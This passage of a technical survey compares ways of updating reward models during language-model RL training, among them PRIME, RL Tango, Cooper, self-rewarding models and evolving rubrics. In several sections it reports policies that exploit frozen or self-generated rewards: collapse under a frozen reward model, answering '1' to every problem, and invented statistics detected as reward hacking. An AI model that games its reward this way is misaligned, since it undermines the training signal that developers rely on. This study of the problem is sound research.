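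Whatever the explanation, the nudge changes only how the policy learns. The reward model still changed after every batch, so a constantly changing reward doesn't necessarily make training unstable. *Cooper* (2025) also reports stable training with a reward model that changed alongside the policy.

### How much of the gain comes from updating?

The tenfold saving in labels comes from both updating and exploration. The clearest evidence for updating is that periodic training beat offline training, since the two methods differ mainly in which policy wrote the responses. Besides changing the frequency of updates, the online method includes the nudge and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas offline training uses random pairs. The online method also generates 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, so it saves labels partly by using more computation.

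The benefit of exploration is easier to isolate, because the online and uncertainty-guided methods train in much the same way and differ mainly in which pairs they send for labelling. The uncertainty-guided reward model also has a larger scoring component, but Asghari and colleagues found that this did not help the other methods. Choosing better pairs therefore accounts for most of the difference in performance.

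The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation from the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The experiment used at most 200,000 labels, so the prediction goes 5 times beyond the data for the uncertainty-guided method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If the uncertainty-guided method levelled off earlier, the saving would be smaller. If offline training levelled off first, no number of offline labels might be enough to catch up.

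As in the gold-model experiments, the same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the results. With real people, the method would also need labellers available throughout training, because each update cannot happen until they make their choices.

### How often should developers update?

Asghari and colleagues say that more frequent retraining helps more but requires more computation. Ackermann and colleagues, who retrained the reward model on reweighted old labels, got better results from retraining less often. Retraining every 100,000 samples gave a better final policy than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining every 10,000 did much worse.

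Several differences between the algorithms could explain this:

| | Ackermann and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues' online method |
|---|---|---|
| New labels per update | None | 64 |
| Change to the reward model | Full retraining | One small step |
| Value model | Restarted each time | None |
| What the policy learns from | Individual scores | Comparisons of two responses |

The value model is probably the most important factor. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, its error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each restart, so when the reward model was retrained every 10,000 samples, the value model never had time to become accurate. Each time, Ackermann and colleagues also reset the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past updates, and moved the KL reference. The online method needs no value model, and it compares two responses, so a jump in both scores cancels out.

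Frequent updates also brought new information in only one of the experiments, where each batch of new labels covered responses the current policy had just written. The other experiment reweighted the same labels, which can't reveal a failure that none of them contains. Even so, Ackermann and colleagues note that frequent retraining may help early in training, so it could suit developers who can only do a short run.

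The best retraining frequency may also change during a run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023) retrained its reward model every 400 steps in simple control tasks, but at growing intervals for traffic light control. The reward model's accuracy dropped sharply when the policy's behaviour changed from random to trained, which supports retraining more often early on. A language model that already writes well may not change as abruptly.

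Counting updates can be misleading, because many small updates may change the reward less than one large one. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the variation budget, which adds up how much the reward changes from one episode to the next. For language models, this measure still doesn't fully capture the risk. Raising the scores in the first example from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13 adds a lot to the variation budget but has no effect on GRPO. A small change that reverses the order of two responses adds little, but it can alter what the policy learns.

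Frequent updating also affects the choice of KL reference. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. This reference makes sense when new labels keep the reward model accurate near the current policy.

### Adapting the reward model without full retraining

Some methods adapt the reward model to the current policy without new human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) introduced the self-labelling method that Ackermann and colleagues compared with their own. Later methods make smaller changes to the reward model.

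Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, introduced MetaRM. They observed that during PPO the reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt moved closer together, which left less to guide the policy. MetaRM uses the original comparisons and unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each step begins with a temporary change to the reward model's parameters θ:

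θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

J is larger when the scores of the new responses are further apart, and η is the step size. MetaRM then calculates the ordinary loss on old comparisons using θ′ and uses the result to update the original θ. According to the paper's analysis, this gives more influence to old comparisons that also help separate the new responses.

They tested MetaRM with Llama 2 7B over several rounds. These are the percentages of responses that GPT-4 preferred to the fine-tuned model's, with ties counted separately:

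| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
| Harmlessness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Summarisation | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

Each test used only 100 prompts, so any one of the final declines could be due to chance. But results declined on all three tasks, and human judges' ratings peaked in the same rounds. In its best round, MetaRM beat ordinary PPO by 65% to 5% on helpfulness, 54% to 15% on harmlessness and 62% to 31% on summarisation. Choosing the best round after seeing the results favours MetaRM, and a fairer comparison would run PPO with the original reward model for the same number of rounds.

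MetaRM uses no new evidence about which of the policy's responses is better, so it may push two scores apart in the wrong direction. The scores may also have been right to move closer together, because similar responses should get similar scores, and Dou and colleagues found that PPO made responses much less varied.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. At every training step, R2M updates the component that reads these activations and the one that produces the score, and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. The activations' influence starts at zero and grows gradually, which avoids a sudden jump in the scores. For training data, R2M treats the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. A second training term widens the gaps between scores.

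The researchers combined R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others in its group. For Llama 3 8B, these were the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RLOO with a frozen reward model | 30.2% |
| Updating only the scoring component, without activations | 31.8% |
| R2M without any updates | 27.4% |
| R2M without the highest-versus-lowest comparisons | 35.7% |
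| R2M without the term that widens gaps | 36.2% |
| Full R2M | 38.2% |

R2M raised the win rate on summarisation from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 72.3% to about 69% when the researchers first added the activations, then rose to 77.4% with Qwen 2.5 3B as the policy and 78.6% with Llama 3 8B. This suggests that R2M improved the ranking of responses rather than only exaggerating the differences between them.

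Without the labels it creates for itself, R2M still kept 5.5 of the 8 points it had gained over RLOO. These labels can't correct the score of a bad response that already scores highest, because R2M would label it as the better one. The chat experiments generated only 51,200 training responses, so they provide little evidence about whether such errors would build up in a longer run.

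## What happens in reasoning training, where answers can be checked?

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can label each new solution as soon as the policy writes it. Developers can then keep updating a reward model throughout training without paying labellers or waiting for them.

When a program can label every solution, reasoning training can work without a learned reward model, as DeepSeek-R1's did. But answer checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. They also ignore the steps before the answer, so a solution with one slip in the last line gets the same zero as a nonsensical one. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, because the problem states the conclusion and only the argument can be right or wrong.

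The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model only periodically, on a mix of new and old data. More recent systems update the reward model every few steps. They differ mainly in how they turn a checker's results into training data.

### Making training pairs with a strict checker

*Cooper* addresses the problem of unusual formats. It uses a program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its acceptances are reliable (96% precision). But it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions (63% recall), and its rejections are unreliable because 28% of the rejected solutions were correct.

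The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the solution. Its initial training data consisted of 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, limited to those on which Math-Verify and a 4-billion-parameter language model agreed. On the mathematics part of the test set VerifyBench, the reward model was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Ordinary reward models that don't see the reference answer were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

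Each step of training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy using the scores.
2. The system randomly picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to score the original above the rewritten version.

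Math-Verify's reliable acceptances influence the policy only through the reward model. Its unreliable rejections are used only to confirm that a rewritten solution is wrong. Even so, if the assistant kept the right answer but changed its format, Math-Verify might reject the rewrite, and the reward model would learn to penalise a correct solution.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 problems with three kinds of reward. These were the resulting accuracies:

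| Test | Before training | Math-Verify only | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.10% | 76.44% | 30.78% | 77.02% |
| SVAMP | 84.60% | 87.26% | 72.04% | 87.65% |
| MATH500 | 54.63% | 57.55% | 29.70% | 58.05% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.17% | 23.33% | 1.43% | 23.22% |
| Math Odyssey | 39.33% | 42.83% | 11.89% | 44.17% |
| Average of the five | 54.57% | 57.48% | 29.17% | 58.02% |

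The paper reports an average of 38.91% for the frozen reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%. It uses the higher figure again when it describes a loss of 16 points from the starting model. Based on the five scores, the loss would be about 25 points.

### Does the updating or the checker deserve the credit?

With the frozen reward model, training collapsed around step 120. The reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. Updating the reward model prevented this collapse, and the reward stayed around 0.5 while accuracy kept improving.

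The updated reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench also held steady at about 89.7% throughout training. This shows that the updates did no harm, but it is poor evidence that they helped. VerifyBench is a fixed set of solutions, so the frozen reward model's accuracy also stayed constant, at 89.4%, even while the policy was exploiting that model.

The updated reward model did only slightly better than Math-Verify alone, by 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama 3.2 1B. It did better in eight of the ten comparisons across the two models, so the improvement may be real. But when the researchers converted its scores to pass or fail, like Math-Verify's, the advantage for Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. Li and colleagues' three identical runs differed by more than that on one competition.

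So updating made the learned reward model usable, but the checker, Math-Verify, could have provided almost all of the final performance alone. This is surprising because Math-Verify missed 37% of correct solutions in the test. One possible explanation is that a policy trained with Math-Verify soon learns to write answers in a format the checker accepts, so the checker's low recall matters less as training goes on.

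Simpler remedies might also have worked. The policy trained with the frozen reward model reached about 58% on MATH500 before it collapsed, which is roughly where the updated version finished. Stopping before the collapse would have sacrificed little accuracy on that test, and developers with an answer checker can tell when to stop by measuring accuracy directly. Li and colleagues kept a frozen value model useful by correcting its scores for length and converting them to pass or fail. *Cooper* compared continuous and pass-or-fail scores only for the updated reward model, so it doesn't show whether a similar change would have prevented the collapse with the frozen one.

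### Scoring steps using only final answers

Step-level rewards could provide information that checking the final answer doesn't, but they require labels for the steps. Hiring people to label them is expensive, and sampling many completions from each step to see how often they succeed takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole solutions.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which updates a step-level reward model using only final outcomes. It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows that a reward model trained to judge whole solutions can also score their parts if its score has a particular form. The reward model is itself a language model, and each token receives

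reward = c × log (probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

Here c is a constant, which PRIME sets to 0.05. The solution's total score s is the sum of its token rewards, and 1/(1 + e^−s) is the predicted probability that the solution is correct.

Suppose a solution has two steps. The reward model gives step one a probability e^20 times as high as the reference model does, which adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. It gives step two a probability e^40 times lower, which subtracts 2 points. The total is −1, so the predicted probability of a correct answer is 27%. Training raises the total if the checker accepts the answer and lowers it if the checker rejects it. One outcome can't show which step mattered, but over many solutions, steps gain points if they appear mostly in correct solutions and lose points if they appear mostly in wrong ones.

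*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that this approach used less than 1/38 of the training data and still beat a method that labels steps by searching through possible continuations. Adding that method's step labels brought no improvement.

In PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a checker marks them. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, updates the reward model on the checker's verdicts, and trains the policy on both the verdicts and the reward model's token rewards. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. Every token reward is therefore zero at first, and developers don't need to train a reward model beforehand.

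After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9% for one trained only with the checker. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps and about half the time. The size of the improvement is uncertain. PRIME's average was only 36.5% at step 160, and it added between 1.7 and 3.6 points when used with three other reinforcement learning algorithms.

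### Updated and frozen step rewards compared

Those results compare step rewards with no step rewards. To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues first trained a step-level reward model on 500,000 additional solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They then ran PRIME twice, once with this reward model frozen and once with it updated, and measured how often the reward model scored the policy's correct solutions above its wrong ones.

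The frozen reward model's accuracy started high and gradually fell. The updated one became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. Since both runs began with the same reward model, this is better evidence for updating than a comparison with the checker alone. The frozen model may have got worse because the policy's wrong solutions became harder to recognise as it improved, much as Bai and colleagues found that better responses were harder to rank. But the updated model also had to score an improving policy, and its accuracy still rose.

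A third run, which did best, started its reward model as a copy of the fine-tuned model and trained it only on the policy's own outputs, not on the 500,000 solutions. Cui and colleagues suspect that this reduced distribution shift. If so, a modest amount of data from the current policy helped more than a large amount from other models.

The size of an updated reward model hardly mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six mathematics tests. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger frozen reward models stayed useful for longer. A small model may be enough when it is updated, because it only has to be accurate on what the policy is currently writing, while a frozen model has to handle everything the policy writes during training.

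Cui and colleagues also tried updating the reward model on each batch before scoring that batch. The reward model's accuracy rose, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from memorizing labels the reward model had just been trained on.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as suitable only for tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes. The paper's method trains a similar reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, so it requires only a judgment of which attempt did better.

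### A reward model that explains its verdicts

PRIME's reward model outputs only numbers. In *RL Tango* (2025), the reward model is a language model that comments on each step of a solution, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning trains this model too, without human labels for the steps. The model earns 1 point when its final verdict agrees with the answer checker, and up to 0.8 points for following the required format.

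The policy's reward combines the checker's result with the reward model's marks for each step. In a solution with K steps, each step scores 1/K if the reward model marks it correct and −1/K if not, so the policy can't increase its reward just by writing more steps. With GRPO, the step marks start with a weight of 10%, which falls towards 0.1% during training. The marks therefore guide the policy early on, and it has less to gain from exploiting them later. The reward model trains alone for 40 training steps and is then updated once for every three policy updates.

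Updating the reward model initially made it useless. Most early solutions were wrong, so it soon learned to label every solution incorrect. If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, such a reward model is right 80% of the time, but the policy can't learn from it because every solution gets the same reward. The researchers fixed the problem by weighting correct and incorrect solutions by one over the square root of how often each occurred. With 20 correct and 80 wrong solutions, each correct one then counts twice as much as each wrong one. Researchers can balance a fixed dataset once, before training, but when the labels come from the current policy's solutions, the balance changes as the policy improves.

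After 200 policy steps with GRPO, *RL Tango* averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for training with the checker alone. The gains were similar with two other algorithms. Some of the tests are small, though. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition doubled from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems out of 30. *RL Tango* also matched the checker-only policy's final accuracy after 60 policy steps, but that count excludes the reward model's training and the computation it uses to comment on every solution.

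*RL Tango*'s reward model did learn something about individual steps. It scored 43.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in a solution, so it still misjudged many solutions. The best similarly sized step-level reward model in the comparison scored 42.1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6 when simply asked to find errors.

The researchers then froze one model at a time in a simpler task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. A program can check every step of this task. The policy was most accurate when both models kept learning, and the reward model also got better at judging steps. With the reward model frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below a policy trained with the checker alone. But the frozen reward model was inaccurate from the start, so this result shows that bad step rewards can be worse than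 none, not that a good reward model becomes outdated. When the researchers froze the policy instead, the reward model soon stopped improving because it kept getting the same kinds of solution.

### When a right answer hides a bad step

A reward model trained on final answers can also misjudge steps, because outcome labels mainly teach it how likely a step is to lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is valid. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues call the first property value and the second correctness.

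Suppose a policy can solve a type of problem in two ways. It can check a few cases and assume the pattern continues, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Or it can write a full derivation, which gives the right answer only 60% of the time because it has more steps to get wrong. A reward model trained on outcomes will learn to score the guess higher. Further updates will strengthen this bias, because the checker marks guesses correct more often and its labels don't contain the information needed to fix it.

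Valid steps can lose points for a similar reason if they often come before an arithmetic mistake. The checker can also reject correct solutions. *Cooper* doesn't treat rejected solutions as examples of bad work, but PRIME and *RL Tango* learn from rejections directly. If their checkers wrongly rejected as many solutions as Math-Verify did on VerifyBench, more than a quarter of the solutions labelled wrong would be correct, and the reward model could learn to penalise sound steps that lead to unusually formatted answers.

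Cui and colleagues cite a theorem about reward shaping as a reason to worry less about errors in PRIME's step rewards. In this kind of shaping, developers give each state a "potential" and reward the policy for every increase in it. Under the theorem's conditions, this can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But the increases along a solution add up to its final potential minus its starting potential, so in tasks that end, the guarantee requires every solution to end at the same potential. In PRIME, the final potential is the reward model's score for the whole solution, which varies. A solution that is scored too highly still earns extra reward, so the reward model's accuracy matters.

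*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related danger, that adding up imperfect step rewards also adds up their errors, so a policy can gain reward from steps that score too high. Liu and colleagues report that step-level reward models are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but that rewarding only the outcome can work better in reinforcement learning, where step-level models may lead to severe reward hacking.

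### Filtering out lucky guesses

*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAPO, a method meant to keep misleading outcomes out of the reward model's training data. EAPO trains models to answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The policy first quotes the relevant passages and then reasons from them, but it can reach the right answer even when it quotes the wrong evidence. In one example, a model correctly answers "3 channels" but cites MrBeast's YouTube channel when it should have cited an Indian one.

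The reward model compares the evidence from six responses to the same question and scores each response's evidence from 1 to 5. The evidence score makes up 30% of the policy's reward, the answer 60% and the format 10%. A language model decides whether the answer matches a reference, so this outside check is less exact than a program comparing two numbers.

Guan and colleagues fine-tune the reward model every 20 steps on recent responses where its score agrees with the outcome. They keep only high-scoring evidence that led to a right answer and low-scoring evidence that led to a wrong one.

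Suppose 60 of 100 responses have good evidence, and good evidence leads to a right answer 90% of the time and poor evidence 25% of the time. Then 64 answers would be right, and 10 of those, or 16%, would rest on poor evidence. If the reward model judges evidence correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, then removing responses whose evidence it judges poor leaves about 45 right answers. Only two of those rest on poor evidence, so the share of misleading examples falls from 16% to about 4%.

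The filter is much less effective against a consistent error. Suppose the reward model always gives high scores to long quotations, even irrelevant ones. The filter discards an example with a long, irrelevant quotation if the answer is wrong, because the score and the outcome disagree, but keeps it if the policy happens to guess right. The reward model would then train only on the cases that seem to confirm its mistake.

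EAPO's short training runs showed no sign of such a decline. Guan and colleagues tested how often the reward model picked the best evidence from six options, which they determined by comparing each option with passages that a stronger model had selected using the correct answer. The reward model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.0% over 60 steps. With a frozen reward model, the policy's performance on one set of questions levelled off after about step 50, while the policy with the updated reward model kept improving. Updating the reward model took only about 2 GPU hours, compared with 72 for the reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter policy.

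These were the average scores on eight tests:

| Model | Before training | Rewarding answers only | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% |

Three people also read the evidence that the two trained policies gave for 100 questions both had answered correctly, without knowing which policy had produced it. They judged that the evidence alone supported the answer in 97.3% of cases for EAPO and 92.6% for the policy rewarded only for answers. Both comparisons measure the benefit of rewarding evidence at all, so they don't show how much of that benefit came from updating the reward model.

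The answer check remained essential. When Guan and colleagues raised the weight on evidence from 30% to 50% and lowered the weight on answers to match, the Thinking model's average fell from 63.1% to 59.2%, which was no better than without the evidence reward.

### Updating a reward model for proofs

A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to find flaws in such proofs and uses it as the reward model for a policy that writes them. Training alternates between improving the two models. The policy also learns to look for flaws in its own proofs and fix them before submitting its final version.

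As the policy improves, its proofs become harder to check, and the reward model needs labelled examples of these harder proofs. The researchers produce the labels automatically by using more computation to check each proof. For example, if a single check has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw, eight independent checks would all miss it less than 2% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can then teach the reward model to find similar flaws in a single check.

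Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight independent checks will report one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported flaws are real. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented flaws and that the finished model performed strongly in competition mathematics.

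The calculation for eight checks assumes that their errors are independent. If the reward model always misses a certain kind of flaw, all eight checks will miss it, just as an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Meta-verification doesn't help, because it examines only the flaws that a check reports. The automatic labels would then mark the flawed proofs as sound, and the next round of training would teach the reward model to keep accepting them.

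## Can a model revise its own grading when nothing can be checked?

No program can check whether a short story is moving, whether advice about a family quarrel is wise, or whether a research report left out the most important study. Researchers have built systems that avoid relying on human labels for such tasks by updating the grader from models' own judgements, sometimes without any correct labels.

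### Learning from its own verdicts

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The same weights wrote and graded the answers, so every round of training also changed the grader.

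Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grades also matched human rankings it had not trained on slightly more often (81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%), so the grader doesn't seem to have got worse. But its answers became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged the test, tends to favour long answers. Two rounds are also too few to show what would happen if the process continued.

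### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three methods from 2025 that use no grading step. TTRL has the model answer a question many times and takes a majority vote to produce the reward. EMPO bases the reward on entropy, which measures how much outputs vary, and INTUITOR bases it on the model's certainty about its own output. These rewards come from the current policy, so they change when the policy does.

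Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set. On each problem in the other half, it has a 30% chance of being right and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 45%, and it agrees with the majority answer 50% of the time. If training on majority votes makes the policy always give its most common answer to each problem, agreement rises to 100%, but accuracy rises only to 50%, because the policy now gets every problem in the harder half wrong.

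*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on their own majority votes in mathematics at first improved about as much as models trained on correct answers. In longer runs their accuracy collapsed, and they gave the same final answer to unrelated problems. A policy that answers "1" to every problem agrees with itself perfectly, so it gets full reward. Training was stable when the researchers took the majority answers from a fixed, earlier version of the model instead. Some of those answers were wrong, but the policy couldn't change them, so answering "1" to every problem would have earned very little reward.

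Rewards for confidence have the same weakness, since a policy can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

### Criteria that every response passes

A rubric gives the grader something more specific to judge than its overall impression. In the version that Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use in *DR Tulu*, a judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

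If a report fully meets a criterion with weight 3, half meets one with weight 1, and has a fault with weight −1, its score is (3 + 0.5 − 1)/4, or about 0.63.

A sensible criterion can stop being useful during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives rubrics for a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. One criterion in an early rubric is that the answer is 144, which separates good responses from bad ones while the policy still makes mistakes. Once every response gives 144, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean score. A later rubric asks for the substitution y = 24 − x and the equation A = 24x − x², which can still separate responses that derive the answer from those that only state it.

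This loss of information is called saturation. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in writing tasks by using checklists to score responses from before and after 120 steps of training with fixed rubrics. The average checklist score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. The share of prompts where all responses got the same score rose from 19% to 53%, so the checklists could no longer guide training on about half of the prompts.

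Saturation differs from reward hacking because a saturated criterion may still be valid. If the criterion requiring the right answer is deleted, for example, the policy may start writing elegant derivations of wrong answers.

### New criteria from search results

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long research reports. Before its reinforcement learning began, GPT-4.1 used search results to write grading criteria for most of the training questions, and these stayed in place throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then compared DR Tulu's latest responses and the pages it had retrieved, and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that only some responses contained. Others penalised faults such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can make citations look more accurate.

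To keep the rubric short, the system removes any added criterion on which all responses get the same mark. It then ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a limited number from the top. This solves the problem of saturation, but a large spread doesn't make a criterion important. If half of 16 responses use bullet points, a criterion about bullet points has a standard deviation of 0.5. If only one of the 16 invents a source, a criterion against invented sources has a standard deviation of 0.24 and ranks lower. The rule also removes a criterion that every response fails, even though it may describe what the policy most needs to learn. The permanent criteria limit the damage, and GPT-4.1 can add a deleted criterion again if responses start to differ on it.

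The search results are a partial outside check because GPT-4.1 can use them to compare claims with documents that a response may have missed. However, nobody confirms that the resulting criteria are right.

On four tests of long reports and answers, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9. People wrote or verified the rubrics for these tests, so the model was not graded on criteria from its own training. The judges were less independent, because GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training and GPT-4.1 is the official grader for HealthBench, one of the four tests. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning also doesn't separate the effect of changing the rubrics from the effect of training on any rubrics.

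Li, Chen and colleagues tried DR Tulu's method on creative writing and role-play, where it did no better than fixed rubrics. Their version drew new criteria from the policy's responses, and these tasks offer few facts to look up. One possible explanation is that in DR Tulu the search results helped more than updating the rubrics did.

### Retraining the rubric writer when scores bunch together

RACE, a system by Chen and colleagues, changes its rubrics only when they stop distinguishing between responses. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model applies them.

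The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. If their scores are nearly equal, RACE measures how much the responses themselves differ. It skips responses that are almost identical, but if they vary, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once enough groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal (40% at first, with the threshold adjusted later), RACE pauses the policy's training and trains the model to write better rubrics. It resumes training the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

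Each new rubric is tested on a saved pair and earns

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The gap is the score of the response that scored higher under the old rubric minus the other response's score. If the old scores were 0.90 and 0.84, the old gap is 0.06. A new rubric that gives the same responses 0.80 and 0.70 has a gap of 0.10 and earns the maximum reward of 1. If the new scores are instead 0.70 and 0.80, the gap is −0.10 and the reward is −1.

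The second rubric might be the better one. If the old rubric preferred the wrong response, RACE penalizes any rubric that corrects the mistake. The method can sharpen the grader's existing preferences, but it cannot identify which are wrong. When the old scores are exactly equal, a tie-breaking rule decides which response counts as better. About 5% of the gaps between old scores were smaller than 0.025. The frozen judge keeps the meaning of a rubric from shifting, but it does not independently check whether the old preferences were correct.

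After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM, a similar system that switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps, averaged 71.3%, and training with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 71.0%. All eight tests have answer keys, so the gain didn't depend on a related judge. But the tests don't show whether RACE improves advice or conversation, which its training prompts included.

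RACE's advantage depended on its settings. The method adjusts its thresholds towards a target share of skipped groups and target lengths for the two kinds of training. Changing either target lowered the average to 71.4%, about the same as EvoLM's. Updating the policy on every group, including those with nearly equal scores, lowered it to 70.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing which groups the policy learned from, and these results don't isolate the contribution of better rubrics.

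RACE also didn't eliminate saturation. In 24.5% of groups, all eight responses still got the same score, and in almost all of those groups every score was at least 0.8. But the share of groups with identical scores didn't grow during training, whereas in Chen and colleagues' run with fixed 50-step phases it rose from 32% at step 200 to 44% at step 1,000.

A more accurate grader doesn't necessarily train a better policy. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well graders pick the best response, a frozen conventional reward model scored 86.4%, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2%. But the policy trained with the conventional model averaged 63.5% on the eight tests, the lowest of all the methods.

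### Testing a new reward before using it

EvoRS can change more than the criteria. Its reward is a small program that may combine an overall quality score, a checklist and penalties for particular faults. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their scores for weaknesses and may propose several revised versions of the program. Between revisions, the reward stays fixed and Qwen3.5-27B does the grading.

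EvoRS scores the same recent responses with the current reward and with each proposal. It rejects any proposal that fails to run, makes measures of reliability noticeably worse, or leaves too little difference between scores. From the rest, it chooses the one that best fixes the problem GPT-5.4 identified without disturbing the scores of good responses. It keeps the current reward if no proposal is better.

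In the writing run, responses containing leftover placeholders and word-count tags were still getting high scores. At step 15, EvoRS added a penalty that multiplies the rest of the score:

final reward = quality score × penalty factor

The factor is at most 1, so a response can't earn extra reward by avoiding these faults. At step 50, GPT-5.4 proposed a harsher penalty for generic padding. The test showed that this penalty would push scores closer together, so EvoRS rejected it.

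Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several kinds of reward and averaged the ratings from three judge models, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The last column shows the percentage of writing responses in which a separate auditor model detected signs of reward hacking, such as invented statistics.

| Reward | Writing | Role-play | Hacking in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
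| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | 5.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

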